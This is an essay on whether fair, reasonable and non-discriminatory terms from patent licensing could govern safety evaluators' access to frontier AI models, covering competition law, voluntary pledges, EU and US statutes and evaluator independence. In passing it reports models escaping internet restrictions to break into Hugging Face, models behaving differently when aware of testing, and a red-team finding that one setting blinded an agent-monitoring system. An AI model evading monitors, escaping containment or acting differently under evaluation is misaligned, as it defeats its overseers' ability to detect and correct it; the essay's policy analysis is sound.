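# Fair and non-discriminatory terms for safety evaluators' access to frontier AI models

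## What FRAND terms are and what safety evaluators ask for

Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms are a standard for the conditions on which a firm must let others use something they need. The standard developed in patent licensing, especially for mobile phones, and versions of it also appear in telecoms and data law. Organisations that test the most capable AI systems for danger cannot do much of their work without access from the companies that build them, and those companies largely set the conditions. As of December 2026, no known law or company policy applies FRAND by name to this kind of access. Extending the standard from patents to AI models is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how similar the two situations are.

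### The FRAND promise

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different manufacturers work together. For example, a phone from Korea can connect to a mast in Portugal because both follow the same standards. Engineers from across the industry write these standards in bodies such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), and many of the techniques they choose are patented. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. If no product can comply with a standard without using the invention, the patent is called a standard-essential patent (SEP).

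A standards body can easily swap one technique for another while a standard is still a draft. A few years later, millions of chips, handsets and base stations use the chosen technique, and no single manufacturer can switch to another on its own.

Suppose a committee has to choose between two methods of correcting errors in a radio signal for a new phone standard. One firm holds a patent on the first. The second is free but needs a slightly larger chip, which adds 10 cents to the cost of each phone. Before the committee chooses, no manufacturer would pay the patent owner more than 10 cents a phone, because it could use the free method instead. The committee picks the patented method. Two years later, a manufacturer has designed its phones around the standard and earns $20 on each of them. A phone without the patented method will not connect to any network, so the owner can charge $5 or $15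 a phone and the manufacturer will still do better to pay than to close the factory. The invention has not improved, so anything above the original 10 cents comes from the manufacturer's lack of an alternative. Using the other side's dependence to extract terms it would not have accepted beforehand is called hold-up.

Standards bodies try to prevent it by asking the owner to promise to license on FRAND terms. If the owner refuses, the committee leaves the technique out of the standard. An owner who agrees can no longer keep the invention to itself but gains royalties from a whole industry. In *Microsoft v. Motorola*, a US appeals court treated the promise as a binding contract that manufacturers can enforce, even though the owner made it to the standards body.

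The three terms cover different things, although they overlap in practice. "Fair" mostly concerns conditions other than price. It stops a patent owner from forcing a manufacturer to take unwanted patents along with the ones it needs, hand over its own patents for nothing, or stop dealing with the owner's competitors. "Reasonable" concerns the royalty, which should reward the inventor for what the invention contributes. How much of the value of the standard itself an owner may also claim is the most disputed question in the field. The combined royalties must also be affordable, since a phone maker needs licences from many owners and many small royalties can add up to a ruinous total. "Non-discriminatory" means that manufacturers in a similar position get similar terms, so that an owner cannot favour an ally or cripple a rival. An owner may still charge less to a customer who buys in volume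 or has good credit.

FRAND terms don't specify a royalty rate or a formula for calculating one, so courts have had to work out both. Manufacturers can abuse their position too, so courts have also had to protect patent owners. In what lawyers call hold-out, a manufacturer keeps using the invention while it drags out negotiations, knowing that at worst it will have to pay what it would have owed anyway.

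### Frontier models and the people who test them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is at most a year behind the best in existence. The core of such a model is its weights, an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers.

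Outsiders reach these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive the model's answers. This is black-box access, in which the user sees only the inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets the user see the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, which changes the weights and so the model's behaviour. A developer can offer fine-tuning through an API without releasing the weights, by letting customers upload examples and use the altered model remotely. Evaluators want to fine-tune models to find out what the models could do for someone who trained them for a harmful task.

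Here, an evaluator is any organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. Testing might establish how well a model can plan a cyberattack, while checking a claim might mean confirming that a monitoring system covers what the developer says it covers. An auditor does such work against a set standard. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside teams examined GPT-5's offensive hacking, its planning of laboratory experiments, how long it could work on its own, and whether it would deceive or undermine the people overseeing it.

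Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then addressed them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise from March 2026 in which a staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one configuration setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that monitoring would probably miss it. METR judged that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have spotted the flaw.

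Any customer can buy an account and test a released model, but customers cannot buy access to a model before its release, the versions that the developer uses only internally, or the raw record of the model's reasoning. They also cannot buy access to a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Evaluators need one because a model may refuse a task that it is able to do. Much evaluation work therefore depends on the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developer. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download.

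Evaluators now ask for more access than they used to. Until recently, developers typically gave them a late checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from near the end of training, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this comes too late and covers too little, because a model can do damage inside the company long before launch and much of the risk depends on the controls around it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models got round restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies had already supplied their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend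 that evaluators work inside the developer with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that developers give reasons for denying requests.

As of December 2026, access is still mostly voluntary, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a new Illinois statute provide for outside evaluation or audit. Developers negotiate access with one evaluator at a time, and the terms of these contracts are rarely public. Developers are moving towards embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November.

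OpenAI's programme also shows that a promise of access can mean little when nobody has defined what it covers. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the resulting access far narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the four organisations, also describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Altman's promise lacked the institutional setting of a FRAND promise, which a patent owner makes to a standards body, under a written policy, in exchange for a place in the standard.

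### How an evaluator differs from a patent licensee

A patent licence benefits both the owner and the manufacturer, who disagree over how to divide the proceeds. An evaluator, by contrast, judges the firm that gives it access, and its findings may lose the firm customers or lead to lawsuits against it. Charnock and colleagues count this among developers' main worries about embedded evaluation, citing the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to produce a consultant's report on its own data breach. They also note that a voluntary system leaves only the developers who take part exposed. A developer may well have reason to prefer a lenient evaluator, or none at all, while a patent owner has no particular reason to prefer an incompetent licensee.

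Developers benefit from outside testing. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and caused it great cost, and an evaluator who finds such a flaw early saves the company money. But a private report is enough to give the developer that benefit, and publication harms its reputation. The developer may therefore gain most by giving evaluators deep access and keeping their findings private. Terms can be generous on price and scope and still be unfair in what they let the developer withhold from the public.

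METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether redactions are justified. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That reason may be valid, but readers can't check it. They have to rely on METR's right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Patent licensing offers little guidance, since a licensee does not normally need the patent owner's permission to report what it has learned.

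In patent licensing, royalties flow from the licensee to the owner, and most litigation over FRAND prices is about whether they are too high. Safety evaluators, by contrast, may receive support from the companies they evaluate. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though it uses access and tokens (the units of text by which developers meter use) that companies have provided. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of the computing. In a conventional audit, the company under examination pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to that model explored urgently, because an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a motive to please the client. So the usual danger with evaluators is dependence on the provider's money, which a cap on prices does not address. Overcharging could still be a problem for a university group that needs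 millions of queries and has to pay the commercial rate. The price may shut the group out as surely as a refusal would, and in that case the patent tools would fit better.

The comparison with patents is weakest on security. A patent is public, and a licence permits the use of something anyone can already read, so granting another licence does not make the owner more likely to lose the invention. Model weights are secret, but they fit on a storage device, and a developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Charnock and colleagues warn that attackers who gained an evaluator's access might steal the weights, remove safety controls or plant hidden backdoors, and that the danger is greatest with interfaces that expose the model's internals. Evaluators do attract attackers. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that thieves took one of METR's API keys in March 2026 and ran up a large bill,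 and that in May intruders probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. The stolen key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, so these incidents do not establish that evaluators leak sensitive information.

How much a developer risks depends on what it shares. Black-box queries to a released model expose little more than an ordinary customer's account does, whereas a copy of the weights on an evaluator's server exposes nearly everything. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and machines reduces the risk of theft, but they can overhear conversations and take know-how to their next job. Charnock and colleagues propose a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They add that evaluators under strong enough restrictions might in some respects be a smaller risk than the developer's own staff,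 who may be free to move straight to a rival. The risk of leaks gives a developer a reason to refuse access that the owner of a published patent rarely has. A developer could also use that risk as a pretext, so whoever judges the terms has to decide whether the concern is genuine.

The last difference is that a patent's text defines the invention in the same words for every licensee, whereas developers revise their models and the software around them all the time. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight influenced what they did. An evaluator could receive exactly the access in the contract, run competent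 tests, and learn mainly how the model acts when it is being tested. A second evaluator with the same terms might reach the same false conclusions, and neither would have grounds to complain of discrimination.

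## Establishing whether a developer has a duty to give access

FRAND terms govern how a firm shares something it already has a duty to share. A patent owner who has promised nothing to a standards body can usually turn a manufacturer away, and no court will then ask whether the royalty would have been reasonable. An evaluator with a poor access contract, or none, must likewise show why the developer owes access before anyone can judge the terms. The duty could come from competition law, a promise that outsiders can enforce, or a statute.

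### Competition law

Firms are generally free to choose whom they deal with. Competition law limits that freedom for firms with great market power, through section 2 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Several developers sell frontier models, so none is obviously dominant. An evaluator could argue that each model is its own market, because nobody can assess one company's model by testing another's. In 1992 the US Supreme Court let a similar claim go to trial, brought by independent repair firms that needed parts for Kodak copiers, but later courts have applied the idea narrowly.

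If the evaluator gets past that point, the American precedent most helpful to it is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company ran three of the four mountains at a Colorado resort, and for years it had sold a joint lift ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. It then offered Highlands a share of the revenue too low to accept, dropped the joint ticket, and refused to sell Highlands lift tickets for its three mountains even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company, which had ended a profitable arrangement and given up sales without any convincing business reason except to hurt a smaller rival.

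*Trinko* (2004) narrowed that opening. A federal statute obliged Verizon to let rival phone companies use its local network in New York, and a customer of one rival complained that Verizon was filling the rivals' orders late or not at all. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its reluctance to share when compelled did not reveal an anticompetitive motive. The services also lay deep inside its network, and it did not sell them to the public. Regulators were already enforcing the statute and had made Verizon pay its competitors $10 million.

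A developer that closes an evaluator's ordinary API account after the evaluator publishes a critical paper, while selling the same account to everyone else, behaves rather like the ski company that refused to sell its lift tickets to a rival. A helpful-only model or an unreleased checkpoint is more like Verizon's internal services. Suddenly ending early access that an evaluator has had for several years falls somewhere between these cases, although the developer gives up little revenue if the evaluator never paid.

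Even the closed account would probably not be enough to establish a duty. Highlands lost skiers to the company that refused to deal with it, but most evaluators do not compete with developers. When a developer shuts out an evaluator, rival developers can still sell their models as before. An evaluator could argue that customers need independent findings to compare models on safety, so suppressing the findings weakens competition between developers. The argument makes economic sense, but to accept it a court would have to go further than *Aspen Skiing*, and the Supreme Court has been moving the other way.

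The starting point in European law is *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted its larger competitor, Mediaprint, to deliver the paper through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant, has no objective justification, and concerns a service with no actual or potential substitute. The publisher lost because newspapers could also reach readers by post, in shops and at kiosks. Most applicants fail to show that there is no substitute, but an evaluator can show this easily because nothing can replace the model it wants to test. The evaluator would struggle to meet the condition on competition, because it has no rival product for the refusal to eliminate.

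The Court relaxed the test in *Alphabet v AGCM* (2025), the Android Auto case. Enel X, an Italian company, had an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Because Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps as well as its own, the Court did not require Enel X to show that access was indispensable. A refusal could be an abuse if access would make the app more attractive to consumers and the refusal was capable of harming competition. Google might also have to develop the software template the app needed, within a reasonable time and for an appropriate fee, unless doing so would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

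By analogy, a developer that has opened its API and fine-tuning service to outside businesses could not defend a refusal merely by showing that the evaluator can manage without them. The developer might also have to build a new interface. Model weights, which the developer keeps for its own use, would still fall under *Bronner*. However, both rulings require harm to competition, which an evaluator that publishes safety reports will struggle to show.

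A few evaluators could show that they compete with the developer. A comparison of developers' practices by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, lists Microsoft's AI red team among the outside testers of GPT-5, and Microsoft trains its own models. A testing firm might also compete with a developer that sells testing tools. Competition law therefore gives the most help to applicants that a developer has the strongest commercial reason to keep out, and almost none to a university group or a nonprofit.

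### A promise that outsiders can enforce

A phone maker's right to a FRAND licence comes from the patent owner's written undertaking to ETSI. The undertaking is meant to benefit a definite class, namely anyone who makes products to the standard. French law governs the undertaking and lets two parties create a right for a third, so a manufacturer who never dealt with ETSI can still rely on it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is the closest thing American developers have to a common promise. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump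 called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Dario Amodei, who signed it as Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

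An evaluator turned away by one of the six developers could do little with the Accord, because it has no enforcement procedure and a developer can comply by hiring one auditor of its own choice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, so two developers could both comply through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the missing definitions also matter legally. A court can work out a reasonable royalty from a short promise to license because it can look at other licences, but it has much less to go on when the promise is to have an auditor.

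Developers' individual pledges have the same weakness. Sam Altman, for example, promised "employee-like access" without defining it, and no particular evaluator gave OpenAI anything in return. An American court can sometimes enforce a promise made without anything in return if someone reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so. An evaluator that had hired staff for a specific, promised project might therefore recover its costs, though it would be less likely to obtain the access itself. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements that affected a share price. Either threat could make a developer more careful about its pledges, but the evaluator would not control the claim in either case.

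A developer could quite easily make its pledge binding by signing an undertaking with a standards body or a public institute. The undertaking would identify the class of evaluators who may rely on it, describe the access, and name the court that will hear disputes. In English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a third party enforce a contract that expressly gives it that right, even if the contract identifies it only as a member of a class. Developers have had no incentive to sign comparable to that of patent holders, who give undertakings to have their technology included in a standard. Governments could create one, for instance by buying only from developers that have given the undertaking.

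If several developers signed, they might prefer to run access through a shared body, which could vet evaluators once and offer them one contract. This would raise the question of whether each developer's individual promises also applied to the body's terms. A dispute over patents for connected cars has raised almost the same question.

Tesla wanted to sell cars with 5G connections in the UK. About 65 patent owners, including InterDigital, license their patents for such cars through a platform run by Avanci. Avanci charges one fee for all of the roughly 170,000 patents, but it owns none of them and has made no promises to ETSI. Tesla thought the fee was too high, and in December 2023 it asked the English courts to declare what a FRAND fee would be.

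The High Court struck out the claim, and a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed. D Young & Co's *UK FRAND decisions* explains that, in the majority's view, a patent owner's undertaking to ETSI concerned licences between that owner and a manufacturer and did not straightforwardly extend to a platform. Tesla had also sued only one of the many owners whose patents the licence would cover.

In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Tesla, Inc and another v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026). It held that joining a platform does not release an owner from its duty, and found nothing in the undertaking to suggest that the duty ends when owners license through an agent. Tesla could also seek a declaration against Avanci, although Avanci had promised nothing, because the claim concerned a legal right and Avanci had set the fee. Solicitors Journal's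 *Tesla v InterDigital* adds that the judges thought the Court of Appeal had answered an argument Tesla was not making. Tesla accepted that owners need not license together, and argued only that an owner that does so keeps its earlier obligation.

The ruling established only that Tesla's case has a real prospect of success, and no trial has yet settled whether the fee is FRAND. It is still a useful starting point for a drafter. If developers had each given an enforceable undertaking, they could not easily escape it by having a joint body handle admissions, and an evaluator might be able to challenge the body's terms directly. Any such challenge would depend on the developers' earlier promises, so if they set up a scheme without making any, a rejected evaluator would have nothing to enforce.

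Two other features of the case apply less well to model access. First, the court gave weight to the fact that negotiating separately with every patent owner is practically impossible, which supports the idea that only a platform licence can be FRAND. An evaluator who wants access to the leading American models has perhaps half a dozen companies to approach, so a developer could more plausibly insist on a separate negotiation. Second, the English courts had jurisdiction because the claim concerned UK patents, which are property in the UK. A promise of model access is not tied to a country in this way, so it should name its governing law and its court.

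### Statutes

The European Union has the strongest access power. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model when the information a provider has supplied is not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office is investigating systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

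An outside evaluator benefits from Article 92 only if the Commission appoints it, and nobody has a right to an appointment. The Act also gives downstream providers, meaning companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, a right to complain to the AI Office about infringements. An organisation that only tests models does not have this right, though it can still send the Office what it knows.

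Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It does not require them to use outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does, but the code is voluntary; providers can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. Another appendix covers the access those evaluators should receive.

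The duty has two exceptions: a developer need not use external evaluators if it has shown the model to be as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could let a developer avoid external evaluation by offering bad terms. Suppose a developer offers three days of access to a filtered model and demands a veto over publication. Every competent evaluator declines, and the developer reports that it could find nobody. The AI Office could prevent this by treating a search as reasonable only if the developer had offered FRAND terms. No provision requires it to do so, but "reasonable efforts" could be read that way, which would give FRAND a practical role without new legislation.

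A developer's choice of evaluator can also be hard to check. In the Institute's comparison of 2025 practices, Google DeepMind and xAI both reported using external testers but did not name them. The Institute found no mention of external evaluation for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it is still bound by Article 55 but can show compliance in another way. If a signatory ignores Appendix 3.5, the Commission can examine under the Act whether it has met Article 55 and fine it if not, but the rejected evaluator receives neither damages nor access.

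The US federal government has arranged access for itself, but only with developers' consent. Under Executive Order 14409, officials use a classified test to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities, then ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to a group of "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it, and because there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. In August, leading developers agreed to a voluntary framework for federal review, but it was not public (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), so evaluators could not use its terms as a benchmark for their own.

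The states have gone further than the federal government, although only one of the three main state laws applies in December 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January, covers developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer may give third parties little or no role in its framework, but if it pledges a larger one there, SB 53 can make that voluntary pledge an enforceable duty. An evaluator negotiating with a developer should therefore ask for the main commitments to be included in the framework as well as in the contract.

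New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It applies to developers above the same revenue threshold, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It does not give evaluators a right to demand access. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. This will strengthen the position of auditors as a group, because developers will have to give at least one auditor access to comply. However, an auditor whose terms a developer dislikes may still lose the work to one that asks for less.

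As of December 2026, only the Commission and the experts it appoints can legally require outside access to a frontier model. Other evaluators depend on a contract, or on a regulator's willingness to enforce duties that developers owe to the public. For them, FRAND is currently a standard to write into a contract, an undertaking or a regulator's guidance.

### When developers agree on terms together

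Developers could fill that gap by adopting common terms, but this could raise problems under competition law, which treats agreements between competitors most severely. The Accord's signatories compete with one another, and it already commits them to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, as Mascellino notes.

A lawsuit that four subscribers to AI services filed in a California federal court on 18 September 2026 shows how such a claim might be argued. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow down AI development, which they say reduces the value of what subscribers pay for. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the alleged agreement consists largely of an essay by Amodei and same-day public replies from three other leaders. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver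 for certain conversations about safety, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to companies deciding together to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself.

Some shared access terms would resemble the conduct in that complaint. If six developers agreed that none would release a model until evaluators had studied it for a month, a subscriber could say that they had jointly delayed a product. Agreeing on what to pay auditors would be worse, because all six are about to buy the same service and a shared price ceiling would make them a buyers' cartel. A shared list of unwelcome evaluators would look like a boycott. By contrast, a common log format or security questionnaire would hardly affect price or output.

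Developers could also break the law by agreeing with one another to withhold information. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The insurers used the X-rays to check whether treatment was necessary, and the dentists said they were protecting patients from bad decisions. The Court held that competitors may not agree to withhold information that customers want when judging a service. An agreement among developers to limit what evaluators may see would invite comparison with this case, even if each developer had a respectable safety reason. White House encouragement would not protect them either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Court held that officials' tacit approval did not give oil companies immunity for fixing prices.

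Standards bodies face the same danger, because their members are often competitors choosing which products will succeed. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit at its annual meeting. Approval failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust judgment over the scheme. Well-run bodies therefore publish their procedures and balance votes among the different interests. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a standard as normally lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt the standard, and access to it is on FRAND terms. A joint access scheme for evaluators could follow the same pattern, with evaluators and public bodies voting on the rules and each developer free to offer more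 than the minimum.

Price and other commercial terms need more care. VITA, which sets standards for specialised computer hardware, adopted a policy under which each patent owner declares its highest royalty and most restrictive other terms before members choose a technique. Members may not negotiate those terms at VITA meetings. The US Department of Justice said in 2006 that it did not intend to challenge the policy. Each developer could likewise publish the most restrictive access, security and publication terms it would impose on a qualified evaluator. Evaluators and regulators could then compare the terms without developers having to discuss them with competitors.

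## Deciding which evaluators qualify

A developer that publishes terms for qualified evaluators must also say who qualifies, because a duty not to discriminate protects only the members of a class. In patent licensing, the class needs little definition because hardly anyone but a manufacturer has a use for a licence. But anyone can claim to be a safety evaluator, including a rival's engineers who want to see an unreleased model. A developer therefore needs entry conditions, and it may be tempted to write them to exclude its critics.

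The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *Metro* (1977), a competition case in which a German television manufacturer refused to supply a cash-and-carry wholesaler that did not meet its conditions for approved dealers. The court held that a manufacturer may limit its dealers if it chooses them on objective criteria, such as technical qualifications and suitable premises, and applies those criteria to all candidates without discrimination. Extending *Metro* to evaluators is an inference, but the rule suits them well. A developer could set strict criteria for access as long as it applied them equally to every evaluator.

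### How EU law vets researchers

The closest working precedent is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines. A public authority, not the platform, decides which researchers qualify. Each EU country has one, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters makes the final decision. For TikTok, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

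Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a researcher applies for a platform's data through an online portal. The application goes either to the Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the platform is established or to the one in the researcher's own country, which makes a first assessment and passes it on. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that applicants must prove they meet the Act's seven conditions. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, and be able to keep the data secure and confidential. The data requested must be necessary and proportionate, the project must study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.

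If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It cannot object to the choice of researcher. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

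*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since October 2025, sets out the detailed procedure. It gives the coordinator 80 working days to decide on an application. Platforms must publish a catalogue of the data they hold, so that applicants know what they can request. The coordinator specifies how the researcher will access the data, for example in a secure computing environment. A platform whose proposed changes are rejected can ask for mediation.

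The route has been slow so far. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026, the Irish coordinator replied that the application failed on five of the seven conditions, including security and independence from commercial interests. Inexperience hardly explains the failure, since two members of the team had taken part in a pilot that discussed the procedure thoroughly. Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (May 2026) that researchers had filed almost 50 requests, none of which had yet given them data. A Commission official said the process was improving as guidance developed.

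Eighty working days is nearly four months, and a developer may finish one model and start testing the next in that time. A scheme for evaluators could avoid most of this delay by assessing applicants and projects separately, since four of the Act's conditions mainly concern the applicant and three the project. A vetting body could approve an applicant for, say, two years, and then do only a quick review of each project. Drafters should also widen the first condition. The Act's definition of a research organisation covers mostly universities and nonprofits, so the condition would probably exclude Goodfire, a company with outside investors that is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors.

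### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The EU's AI Office is developing criteria for judging the external model evaluators that signatories of the code of practice use. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations, and on 21 October it published a report on the discussion. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the system would score evaluators on qualification (knowledge of the risk and skill in evaluating it) and independence (freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence). The experts were generally positive, though some raised concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied in writing, but says its views may change.

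The emphasis on the provider's influence leaves out other conflicts of interest. An evaluator that depends on a rival developer, or on a donor who owns shares in one, could be free of the provider and still have a reason to slant its findings. If the Office adds the scores together, outstanding expertise could also make up for poor independence, so a separate minimum for each would be safer. The Office also speaks of communicating "(parts of)" the system, but an evaluator that fails on an unpublished part cannot correct the fault or contest the result.

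Even a top score would not entitle an evaluator to access, since the developer would still choose among those who passed. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) makes clear that the workshop did not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92. But a list of evaluators who passed would be useful when a developer claims that it could find nobody suitable, because the Office could ask how many of them the developer had approached. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, proposing an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators, in place of vendors that companies select.

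### What counts as independent

Evaluators have written their own standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR (2025) reported that its staff contributed to the standard. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It handles most other conflicts through a general requirement that evaluators disclose potential conflicts and a checklist of particular ones, such as staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor.

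Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist misses the conflicts that matter most. It covers people who currently work for the developer, but not those who recently left or are discussing a job there. One person on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both organizations. A contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others, had come from OpenAI, and the checklist did not show that either. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats an author's interests as relevant for 48 months.

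This criticism is sound and easy to address. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own published disclosures, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have said nothing and still answered every specific question truthfully. AEF-1's general duty to disclose arguably covers such talks, but it lets the evaluator decide what counts. A better rule would require disclosure of any job or paid work for a developer in the past four years. It would also bar anyone who left a developer within the past year, or who is discussing a job with one, from signing the conclusions, though they could still help with technical work. A total ban would go too far, because former employees often know best where to look.

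AEF-1's rule against control covers only the company under evaluation, not its rivals. If OpenAI controlled an evaluator of Anthropic's models, AEF-1 would require disclosure of OpenAI's shareholding but would not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman gives a real but weaker example. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI, but the public announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still owns the stake. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, already narrows the gap. It rules out ownership or governance by any frontier company, as well as other significant business with one. It does not define "significant", and a small shareholding would still be allowed.

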